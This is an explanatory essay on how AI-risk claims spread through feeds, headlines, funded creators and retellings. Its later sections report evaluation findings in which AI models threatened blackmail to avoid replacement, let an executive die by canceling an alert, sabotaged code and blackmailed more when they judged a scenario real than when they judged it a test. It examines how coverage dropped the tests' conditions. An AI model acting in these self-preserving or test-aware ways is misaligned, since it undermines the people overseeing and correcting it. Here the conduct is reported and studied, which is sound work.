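Frightening claims may also spread because people find warnings easier to believe than good news. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* (Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete, 2014) explains why this tendency might have evolved. For our ancestors, ignoring a true warning about a poisonous plant could be fatal, while heeding a false one meant only a missed meal. With claims about benefits, neither mistake is consistently worse. Engineers follow the same reasoning when they build smoke detectors that go off when someone burns toast. The design is sensible, but anyone who counted every alarm as a fire would greatly overestimate the number of fires.

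To test the idea, the researchers wrote two versions of each of ten facts, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit, as in "3 percent of patients suffer a complication" and "97 percent recover without one" (an invented example). The 202 volunteers saw only one version of each fact and rated how true it seemed on a seven-point scale. Hazard versions averaged 4.74 and benefit versions 4.34, a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. In a second study, the effect was strongest in people who see the world as dangerous. Samore suggests in *The Effect of Induced Fear on Culturally Transmitted Credulity Assessments* that the same imbalance in consequences may also help explain why people believe rumors during mass shootings and terrorist attacks.

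Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer studied whether people repeat warnings, which is separate from whether they believe them. *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior*, from Washington University in St. Louis, summarizes their work, and ACSH, an American group that writes about science and health, describes their method. Participants read eight sentences about a product such as hair dye. Two described a danger, two described some other drawback and four were neutral. Each of 25 people chose seven sentences to pass on, the next 25 chose six of those, and so on for five rounds.

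Participants passed on the dangers most reliably, even when the text called them rare or put the risk at 2 percent. When the researchers added benefits that buyers would almost always enjoy, participants still passed on the unlikely dangers slightly more often. Asked which details they wanted to hear more about, they chose the unlikely dangers 63 percent of the time and the likely benefits 34 percent. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution (2017), a general preference for negative or emotional material does not explain the results.

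The indifference to probability matters most for accuracy. If people pass on the 2 percent risk and leave out the 95 percent benefit, what they share is true but gives a disproportionate picture of the risk.

Later experiments complicate this. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) tested the same short stories in two experiments. In the first, 1,080 people retold a story from memory along chains of three, and versions containing a threat survived better than neutral versions. In the second, 1,200 people only said whether they would share the story online. The estimates suggested that people were more willing to share versions with a threat, but the difference was not statistically significant. Negative stories had an advantage in both experiments, and in the second, the odds that people would share them were nearly double. Acerbi used only one story for each type of content, so people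 might have been more willing to share a story with a different threat.

The 2018 experiments on what people choose to transmit are stronger evidence against the threat theory. Participants more often passed on positive, low-arousal stories than negative, high-arousal ones about threats and social interactions. Together, the experiments suggest that threats have their clearest advantage when people condense a text or retell it from memory, and less of an advantage, perhaps none, when people decide whether to share it.

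### Judging whether it is true

People care about truth when they share. Students were more willing to pass on plausible urban legends, and partisans expected more approval for true headlines than for false ones. These findings don't explain why people still share false headlines.

In an influential 2021 Nature paper, *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook and colleagues showed Americans real headlines, half of them true and half false. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones. The second group was willing to share true headlines only 6 points more often than false ones. Most participants also said that sharing only accurate news was important to them. The researchers concluded that people often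 fail to think about accuracy when they share, because the feed draws their attention to other things.

If that is right, a reminder about accuracy should help. An accuracy prompt asks people to judge a single headline before they go on to share others. Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated one of the team's COVID-19 experiments in 2021 and found no significant effect among the first 700 or so participants, then a small one after recruiting about 900 more. Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 of their group's experiments in 2022, with nearly 27,000 participants, and found that prompts cut intentions to share false headlines by about 10 percent. That is a real effect for such a simple measure, but most of the intended sharing of false headlines remained.

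However, *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation of fake news* confirmed that people condemn a falsehood less once they have seen it before. A false claim that has already spread widely may therefore meet less resistance as it spreads further.

A prompt to consider accuracy can only remind people of what they already believe. It should work for claims that readers can recognize as doubtful, such as a report that a chatbot has escaped onto the internet and nobody can switch it off. It can do little to help them judge an estimate of the probability of extinction, which they have no way to check.

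### Thinking of the audience

In Acerbi's second experiment, participants were willing to share 27 percent of the stories anonymously but only 18 percent with friends. He suspects the stories held little personal interest for them. That fits *Perceived self and social relevance of content motivates news sharing across cultures and topics* (Cosme, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which links sharing to how relevant people think a story is to themselves and to others they know.

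Sharing warnings can also improve a person's reputation. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, found that people who mention a danger seem more competent than people who mention something merely unpleasant. Brady and Van Bavel report that partisans who share moral language look more committed to their own side, but that the other side sees them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. The second effect does little harm to someone who posts mainly for allies.

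What people share is a poor guide to what they value. Widely shared content is often not widely liked, which Rathje and Van Bavel call "the paradox of virality" in *Psychology of virality*.

### How far the findings apply to AI

The 70 percent figure for falsehoods transfers least well to AI risk. It depends on a verdict of true or false, and no fact-checker can give one on a forecast about superintelligence. Many errors about AI are also half-truths, such as a real test result reported without the conditions that produced it. In the Twitter study, mixed rumors reached no more users on average than true ones, although one reached 23,228. The study didn't compare exaggerated claims with careful ones, so it can't show that exaggerated AI claims must spread more.

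The findings on arousal and moral language are more likely to apply to AI risk because they cover many subjects, but the size of the effect varies by subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional words helped posts spread when a debate blamed individuals. When the debate was about how institutions govern, the effect weakened or reversed. Verified and institutional accounts also gained less from emotional language than ordinary users did. If this pattern holds for AI, outrage would increase sharing more for a post attacking a particular AI executive than for one about gaps in regulation, and more for an anonymous critic than for a university.

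Threat bias fits some AI claims better than others. A warning that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice resembles the hair-dye experiment because the harm is physical and personal, and the listener can easily avoid it. No individual can easily guard against extinction, and the measures that campaigners propose, such as halting development, would be expensive if the warning were false. The smoke-detector argument is therefore weaker for extinction.

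*‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, a paper on science communication, counts threats to humanity, such as climate change, as the sort of survival information that attracts attention. But in the experiments it reviews, which tested memory, people remembered social information even better than survival information. More people might therefore remember a quarrel between the heads of two AI companies than a warning about what their systems could do.

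## How feeds, headlines and campaign money choose among messages

Feeds, headlines and campaign money determine how many people see a claim about AI and so get the chance to share it. On most large platforms, a ranking program picks what people see by predicting engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time that the platform records. Writers choose headlines that they hope will attract clicks, and campaign groups pay to reach people who would never have looked for their message.

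### How X scores a post

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish much of its ranking code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed one post through the roughly 615,000 lines in X's 2025 release. Each time a user opens the "For You" feed, the software goes through these steps:

1. It gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
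2. It drops posts that are more than 48 hours old and posts the user has already seen.
3. A model predicts how likely this user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it and so on, with 15 predictions per post.
4. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score.
5. It lowers the scores of some posts, such as those from strangers, and can remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labeled as spam or violent.
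6. It shows the top-ranked posts, mixed with advertisements.

In symbols, the score in step 4 is

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, list weights from X's 2023 release of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

Suppose a laboratory reports a worrying test result. One post summarizes it carefully, and another calls the laboratory's managers liars. The probabilities below are invented.

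| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful summary | 10% | 1% | 2% | 0.33 |
| Accusation | 6% | 2% | 6% | 0.86 |

The accusation scores more than twice as high even though the user is less likely to like it, because 0.81 of its 0.86 points come from expected replies. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the weight of a reply to 5. If the other two weights had stayed the same, the accusation would still rank first, with a score of 0.35 against 0.16.

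None of the predictions is about whether a post is true. Accuracy can affect the score through people's reactions, and perhaps through labels such as "low quality" that Grok attaches to posts. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell how Grok assigns these labels, because X released neither their definitions nor Grok's instructions.

The weights also keep changing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that X altered its published weights soon after first releasing them in 2023, and that a predicted "not interested" click counted heavily against a post. The 2025 code listed 30 weights, all set to zero by default. X supplied the real values in a much larger release in August 2026, which Slashdot reported. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code by a user named Mick, says the "not interested" penalty had grown by December to the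 equivalent of about 79 likes. Mick also found rules that would remove reply points from posts that fish for replies, but couldn't confirm that X had switched them on. If it has, the accusation in the example might lose most of its score.

### What engagement ranking amplifies

Researchers can measure the effect of ranking by comparing a ranked feed with one that shows the newest posts first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter in a preregistered audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown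 users more of what they already agreed with.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study of 715 X users that suggests why people get posts they don't want. Researchers surveyed each user on 19 basic values, then scored the posts in two feeds, one from accounts the user followed and one ranked by X. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the ranked feed. People engage more with what they disagree with, and the software counts an angry reply as a sign of interest. If AI posts follow the same pattern, people who think extinction warnings are hype will see more of them than they would choose to, and people who fear extinction will see more posts mocking that fear.

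Neither study scored accuracy. Li and Gao came closer in a study of 40 million tweets about the 2024 American election. They labeled tweets by the reputation of the websites linked in them, but could do this for only 2.2 percent. Among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of all replies, reposts and quotes for tweets linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46 percent for tweets linking to mainstream news. Li and Gao argue that a single engagement score lets quick reactions make up for a lack of thoughtful ones, and so gives unreliable sources more exposure than they would get if replies were required.

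In a simulation of X's ranking, about three quarters of 2,083 other ways to set the weights helped low-credibility tweets relative to mainstream ones. X's August 2026 weights made no significant difference. A rule that held back any tweet with few predicted replies and quotes did better, cutting the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8 percent.

The paper's title overstates its findings. The data suggest that ranking gives unreliable sources some extra exposure, but not that they get more views than mainstream ones. On the real platform, low-credibility tweets averaged only about a third as many views as mainstream tweets. The proposed rule also depends on replies being thoughtful, which the Stanford study gives reason to doubt, since people also reply because a post has made them angry. In the invented example above, a rule that rewarded replies would favor the accusation.

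### Corrections that arrive late

X also lets volunteers attach corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. X displays a note only if people who have usually disagreed with each other rate it helpful. This protects against partisan notes but takes time.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that a post got about 46 percent fewer reposts after a note appeared than it otherwise would have, but only about 12 percent fewer over its whole life. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposting had already happened when the note arrived. Chuai and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no clear drop in engagement with misleading tweets across the platform after Community Notes launched. They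 suspected that notes came too late to stop the early, most viral stage.

The delay probably matters more for errors about AI that take longer to check. Volunteers can expose a fabricated quotation from an AI executive within minutes. But if a post reports a real experiment and omits the unusual conditions that produced the result, someone has to read a long technical paper before writing the note.

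### Headlines and titles

The best evidence on headlines comes from Upworthy, a news site that randomly assigned visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded the clicks, so any difference in clicks must come from the headline. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analyzed about 105,000 of these headline variations in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, while positive words lowered it.

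That is a small effect. If 14 people in 1,000 would click on a headline, one more negative word adds about one click for every 3,000 people. Words of sadness raised the click rate, words of anger made no clear difference, and words of fear lowered it slightly, which might surprise an author of extinction warnings. Among New York Times articles, anger had strongly increased emailing and sadness had reduced it. Clicking and sharing can therefore favor different emotions, and a sad headline may get people to open a story that they then don't pass on.

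Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. The video flopped at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Spartz told an audience of creators he then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video went on to reach 10 million views. He took the new word from a detail buried in Anthropic's paper and made it the first thing viewers read.

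This is one creator's account of one video, and nobody tested the two titles side by side. The video might have taken off anyway, and creators are more likely to tell this kind of story about their hits. The reported change is also much larger than Upworthy's 2.3 percent per word. YouTube's recommendations could explain some of the gap. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, writes in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) that if a video is 10 percent better, YouTube's promotion of it increases by much more than 10 percent. If each round of recommendations depended on the clicks from the round before, an advantage of 2.3 percent would double the audience after about 31 rounds. This is possible, but YouTube has not said whether small advantages compound this way.

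Creators learn from such results. Spartz has since shifted from industry news toward stories about how a superhuman AI might take over. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the research group Palisade, practiced his message on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. Technical terms meant nothing to them, but they wanted to hear more when he said, "I think we might all die."

Adapting a message to a feed doesn't always make it cruder. Trazzi found that his 10- to 20-second clips got few views on TikTok, while most of his viewing time came from clips lasting one to four minutes. That rewards him for keeping more of the speaker's argument.

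### Buying reach

The most direct way to buy reach is to pay the platform. In 2023, anyone could buy a blue checkmark on X, and X's code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with one by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers. The ranking model still receives each author's checkmark status, but Bekavac and Mayer could not determine how much difference it makes.

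Campaigners more often pay people who already have an audience. ControlAI drew about 200 times as many views this way as it did on its own channel. In terms of the Price equation, its money raised $w$, the number of copies, without viewers first having to prefer the message. Paying for reach can help a careless message just as much as a careful one that nobody would otherwise see.

Safety groups also pay for training. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60 percent of their posts dealt with AI's effects on society, such as automation or the risk of catastrophe. The fellows included former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. The condition left them free to reach their own conclusions, though creators who spend eight weeks with people worried about extinction may well come to share that worry.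 Sponsored creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, whose science show ran an episode that ControlAI paid for, said he leaned toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

On the industry side, the main buyer is Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reports that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months and that the law does not require it to name its donors. It later had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's creator program would take more than eight years to spend $10 million. The comparison is rough because Build American AI also pays for ordinary advertising and the institute is only one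 of several safety funders.

Taylor Lorenz revealed in WIRED that Build American AI was paying influencers. The Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the campaign, quotes her report at length in its statement *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). Marketing agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. Lorenz learned of the offers when one agency, SM4, invited her to take part, and several other creators confirmed them.

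The campaign supplied sample lines, including one that began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US" and ended "I'm Team USA!!!" The opening words present a paid message as something the speaker has just discovered. Two influencers, one with 412,000 followers, labeled their posts about the need for American AI as advertisements without saying who had paid, so viewers could tell that money was involved but couldn't judge the motives behind it.

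If a campaign gives 50 creators grants to write their own videos about AI risk, their mistakes will vary, and some may contradict one another. If it has them read versions of the same script instead, an exaggeration in the script reaches all their audiences, and people who follow several of them may mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

### Pricing a viewer's minute

Donors who fund videos have to decide which ones are worth the money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a measure for comparing AI safety channels, borrowing the approach of GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do per dollar. They calculate "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" and divide by cost:

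$$\text{QAVM} = \text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

- $Q_a$ is the value of the audience. An average person in the world counts as 1, and most audiences fall between 1 and 10. An audience consisting only of the American president might count as a billion.
- $Q_f$ is what they call fidelity, or how well a video conveys an important message. They compare it with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. If a donor would give up four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, that video gets 0.25. They expect values from 0.01 to 10.
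- $Q_m$ is alignment, or how closely the message matches what the donor wants to say. It runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite message.

This "fidelity" differs from accuracy to a source. A video could misreport an experiment and still score well on all three factors if it vividly conveyed the danger the donor cares about.

By this measure, good channels delivered about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement would deliver around 24, and paying people the average world wage to watch would deliver 10.

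Reach outweighs fidelity ($Q_f$) whenever views rise by a larger factor than $Q_f$ falls. Suppose people watch a third of a ten-minute video on average, and the video has an audience value of 4 and perfect alignment. If a more sensational version conveys the message only a fifth as well and the other values stay the same, its reach outweighs the lost fidelity once it gets more than five times the views.

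| Version | Views | $Q_f$ | Adjusted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100,000 | 0.5 | 660,000 |
| Sensational, 4 times the views | 400,000 | 0.1 | 528,000 |
| Sensational, 10 times the views | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1,320,000 |

The sensational version wins once it gets more than five times the views. Reach will usually decide which version wins, because view counts vary much more than fidelity scores. Abramovitch and Chen's scores for whole channels ran from about 0.1 to 1, a tenfold range. ControlAI's paid collaboration multiplied its views by 200, which would outweigh a fall in fidelity from 1 to 0.01, the bottom of the expected range.

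Creators and other readers raised many objections, including some about the data. Miles said that the estimate left out his most-watched videos, which appeared on another channel, and put his funding at more than three times the real amount. By his calculation, it understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen answered that the cost figure was meant to include unpaid time. Trazzi said that the figure for time viewers spent watching his TikTok videos was wrong by a factor of ten. One reader pointed out that a fair test of funding videos would also count the channels that failed.

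The quality scores depend heavily on who gives them. Abramovitch and Chen gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall quality score of 0.2, while Trazzi gave it 2.7 using the same definitions. Advertising prices offer a partial check on the audience score. Spartz estimated that a sponsor would pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a long video with a million views, and 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips. But sponsors pay to reach viewers who buy things, and those may not be the viewers who would work on AI safety or write to a politician.

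Other critics doubted that every minute watched is worth the same. Under the formula, 4 million people watching for an hour count for more than 100 million watching for two minutes. Abramovitch replied that long videos are more likely to get people to act, and that he was fairly sure he would choose the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. When Michael Dickens re-ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips moved from near the bottom to first by a wide margin.

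Trazzi's main objection is that donors should count actions. A video by the small channel Siliconversations, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", urged viewers to email their political representatives. It had at most 80,000 views and produced more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. At that rate, a more polished collaboration between ControlAI and the channel Rational Animations, with 1.4 million views, would have produced 35,000 emails. Trazzi believes, from talking to both groups, that the collaboration produced far fewer than the small channel's video. He concedes that counting emails undervalues videos that start someone on a slow career change.

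Counting emails would correct the formula's assumption about minutes, but a false claim can prompt an email as easily as a true one. Trazzi had earlier drafted his own criteria for judging videos, and accuracy was one of them. Multiplying the formula by an accuracy score between 0 and 1 would make little difference, since a video that was half as accurate could still score higher with slightly more than twice the views. To make accuracy count, donors would have to subtract the minutes people spend watching false claims.

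## What is lost when findings are retold

A repost copies a claim exactly, but journalists, speakers and friends put it in their own words, and each leaves something out. Random omissions would make claims vaguer without making AI seem more or less dangerous. To test whether retelling shifts claims in a consistent direction, psychologists use transmission chains, in which one person reads a text and tells a second, who tells a third, and so on. Because there is no selection among messages, these chains isolate the second term of the Price equation, which measures change during transmission.

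### Chains of retelling

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six news articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute, then talked about it with the second person. Each later person relied on what the person before them had said.

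The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the chain added seven new ones, two of which reached the end. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as Greenpeace protests in one and breastfeeding in another.

Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. The researchers' fitted curves imply that by the tenth person, about 24 percent of the negative statements remained but only 11 percent of the positive ones, so a message that began with equal numbers of each would end up about 69 percent negative.

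Listeners' own views shifted with the tone of what they heard. The researchers describe this with a simple formula:

$$r_{\text{after}} = r_{\text{before}} + s\,(n - r_{\text{before}})$$

Here $r$ is how dangerous a person thinks triclosan is, from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the share of negative statements among the positive and negative ones they hear. How easily they are swayed is $s$, which the researchers estimated at 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 percent negative moves to 0.58, then tends to slant their own retelling to match their new view.

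That slant can go in either direction. People tended to cut the parts that contradicted their own view of how dangerous triclosan was, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In computer simulations of like-minded groups, a neutral message became alarming among worried people and reassuring among unworried ones. The real participants were already inclined to worry, which may explain part of the negative drift. An AI test result could therefore become more alarming as safety advocates retell it and less alarming as skeptics do.

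In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether a more frightening subject makes the drift worse and whether going back to the source corrects it. Their 154 participants wrote messages instead of talking. Seven chains started from documents about nuclear energy and seven from documents about food additives. Each set contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements. After the fifth person, every chain split into two branches of three people. In one branch, the sixth person read the original documents as well as the fifth person's message.

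Negative statements made up 74 percent of the total in the nuclear chains and 65 percent in the food-additive chains. Messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain, but messages about food additives did not. A direct comparison of the two trends found no significant difference, however, so this is weak evidence that dread speeds up the drift. Participants' sense of the danger rose by about 13 points out of 100, with similar increases for both subjects.

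After rereading the documents, the sixth person distorted 20 percent of statements, compared with 61 percent without rereading, but the messages were not significantly less negative. In the terms used for AI claims, rereading improved fidelity but did not clearly improve proportion. With only 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in tone. People who already knew more about the subject passed on less negative messages.

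Some of the study's own detail was lost when it was retold. The press release from the University of Warwick (2018) quoted Hills as saying that the more people share information, "the more resilient it becomes to correction". That fits the result for tone, but in the experiment the sources cut factual distortion by two thirds. Pacific Standard's *News on Scary Subjects Gets More Negative as It Spreads* carried a similar quotation and described 154 people in 14 chains of eight. Those chains account for only 112 people, because the article left out the extra branches that tested correction.

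Reassurance can spread faster than alarm. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, players could signal "safe" or "danger" to their neighbors when a disaster might be coming. Safe signals spread faster, even when they were false and the warnings were true. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that when a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further in the first round, but true warnings did better in later rounds. The players passed on ready-made signals, so the results are about what people choose to send, not how they reword it.

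### Exaggeration that starts in the press release

Much of the exaggeration in science news is there before journalists start writing. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described and with 668 resulting news stories. About a third of the releases overstated cause and effect, for example by turning "people who drink more coffee have fewer strokes" into "coffee prevents strokes" (an invented example). When a release did this, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it didn't. For wrongly applying animal findings to humans, the figures were 86 and 10 percent.

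These are correlations, and some findings may simply tempt everyone to exaggerate. But the study found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

Adams and colleagues tested this in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). They took 312 press releases from nine press offices and randomly chose which ones to edit. In some they matched the headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence, in others they added an explicit caveat about cause and effect, and in a third group they did both. Press officers could reject the changes. Releases assigned a better-matched claim were as likely to get coverage as the others (55 percent in each group), and those assigned a caveat were about as likely (53 percent, against 56 without one).

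So careful wording may reduce reach less than campaigners and press officers assume, at least with journalists who cover health. The trial didn't measure clicks or shares, and a caveat that doesn't put off a reporter might still put off a person scrolling through a feed. Even when a press release included a caveat, only about a fifth of the news stories repeated it. A laboratory that wants readers to know its test was artificial would do better to say so in the main claim than in a warning further down.

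### The blackmail test, from report to viral post

In May 2025 Anthropic released the AI model Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page report on its testing, called a system card. In *System Card*, Willison (2025) quotes the passage that made headlines. Anthropic had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It also showed the model emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

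The card added that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* also reports that blackmail occurred when the model's only other choice was to accept replacement, and that when it had more options it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision makers.

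The table tracks four of these conditions across the BBC's story, Shibu's (2025) Entrepreneur article *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, and an X post from February 2026 that NDTV (2026) reproduced. The researcher in the second row is Aengus Lynch, who wrote on X that "we see blackmail across all frontier models".

| Version | Invented company | Only two options | Told to consider its goals | Rare |
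|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's account | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Researcher's X post | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| BBC headline | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| BBC article | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Shibu, headline | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Shibu, article | kept | kept | lost | kept |
| X post, February 2026 | only "in testing" | lost | lost | lost |

Most of the loss happened between article and headline. The BBC's story was accurate, but someone who saw only the headline in a feed read that an AI blackmails people if told it will be removed.

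Headlines that omit these conditions can still differ in accuracy. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) described only an ability, which a contrived test can establish. "Will likely blackmail you" is a prediction about the reader that the 84 percent rate can't support. The chance that a model blackmails someone in ordinary use is the chance that such a situation arises times the chance that the model then chooses blackmail. If one conversation in a million met all the conditions (an invented figure), an 84 percent rate would mean less than one case per million conversations.

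In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. Nolan (2025) put the highest figure in the headline, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The article itself quotes the researchers' warning that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". It also describes a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", in which most models were willing to let a company executive die by canceling an emergency alert.

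Eight months later, a clip of Anthropic's UK policy chief spread on X. An interviewer asked whether Claude had been "ready to kill someone", and she said yes. The post, which began with "BREAKING", claimed she had "just revealed" this, though she had said it the previous year about research that was already public. An NDTV article then described Claude as "planning the murder of an engineer". This combined the engineer from the May test with the death from the June test, in which the person at risk was an executive and the model's part was to cancel an alert. The creator of a video about the blackmail test had similarly put "murder" in its title.

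### Two retellings on one television network

In 2026, one guest on Fox Business exaggerated the June study and another played it down. The network's *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes Betsy Atkins, who chairs a Google Cloud advisory board, as saying that every model "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". But in the blackmail test, the researchers had given the models access to the emails.

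David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, replied that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result". Lynch had indeed written of "hundreds of prompts". In the thread reproduced in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, he explained that he had to make the chief executive unreachable and the deadline imminent before the model would blackmail.

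Sacks left out the result Lynch found most surprising, that prompts the team had tuned on one Claude model also produced blackmail in models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek without any changes. Tuning may explain the first model's blackmail, but it can't so easily explain the others'. Lynch also reported that Claude blackmailed 55 percent of the time when it concluded the scenario was real and 6.5 percent when it concluded the scenario was a test. This difference counts against the view that the model was only acting out a story, although a model's statements about its beliefs are uncertain evidence.

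Researchers disagree about how useful such tests are. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares them with the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, and argues that many studies build elaborate fictions that encourage bad behavior and then report it as "scheming". *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* replies that the tests are meant to show whether a behavior can occur and under what conditions, not how a model usually acts. The reply is right about what the tests can show, but it also means that anyone who retells the result without the conditions leaves out half of the finding.

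A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the exercise was meant to produce "results that are visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). So the scenario was partly designed to be shared, and readers can understand its vivid part, an AI threatening to expose an affair, without knowing any of the conditions.

### How the explanation changed

In May 2026 Anthropic explained why its models had resorted to blackmail, and the explanation also changed in retelling. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training. Anthropic had trained Claude 4 to behave well in chat, but almost none of that training involved acting on its own with tools such as email. The researchers think that in the unfamiliar situation the model fell back on patterns from its original training text, including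 science fiction about badly behaved AI. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, which supports part of this account.

Anthropic's post on X, quoted in heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, gave the "original cause" as "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The headline of GB News' *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* went on to blame "reading too much sci-fi". This retelling left out the gap in Anthropic's own training of the model, an error that made the story stranger and made Anthropic seem less responsible.

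Coverage of the good news also left out its caveats. Heise online reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the test and that the problem was "now considered solved". But Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on situations much like the test can reduce misbehavior on the test without making the model behave much better elsewhere. They had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 this way, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

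### A drone that never flew and bots that nobody feared

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept it from destroying its targets. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, included the story in its published summary, and news outlets around the world picked it up. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run the simulation, though he still considered the outcome plausible. Reporters who wrote "in a simulation" had accurately repeated a qualifier that was already wrong when they received it.

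The 2017 story about Facebook's bots began with a real experiment. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues trained two programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. When both learned by bargaining with each other, their English decayed into repetitive phrases, because the training rewarded good deals but not good grammar. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the language readable. Weeks later, news sites reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, and some falsely said its engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI.

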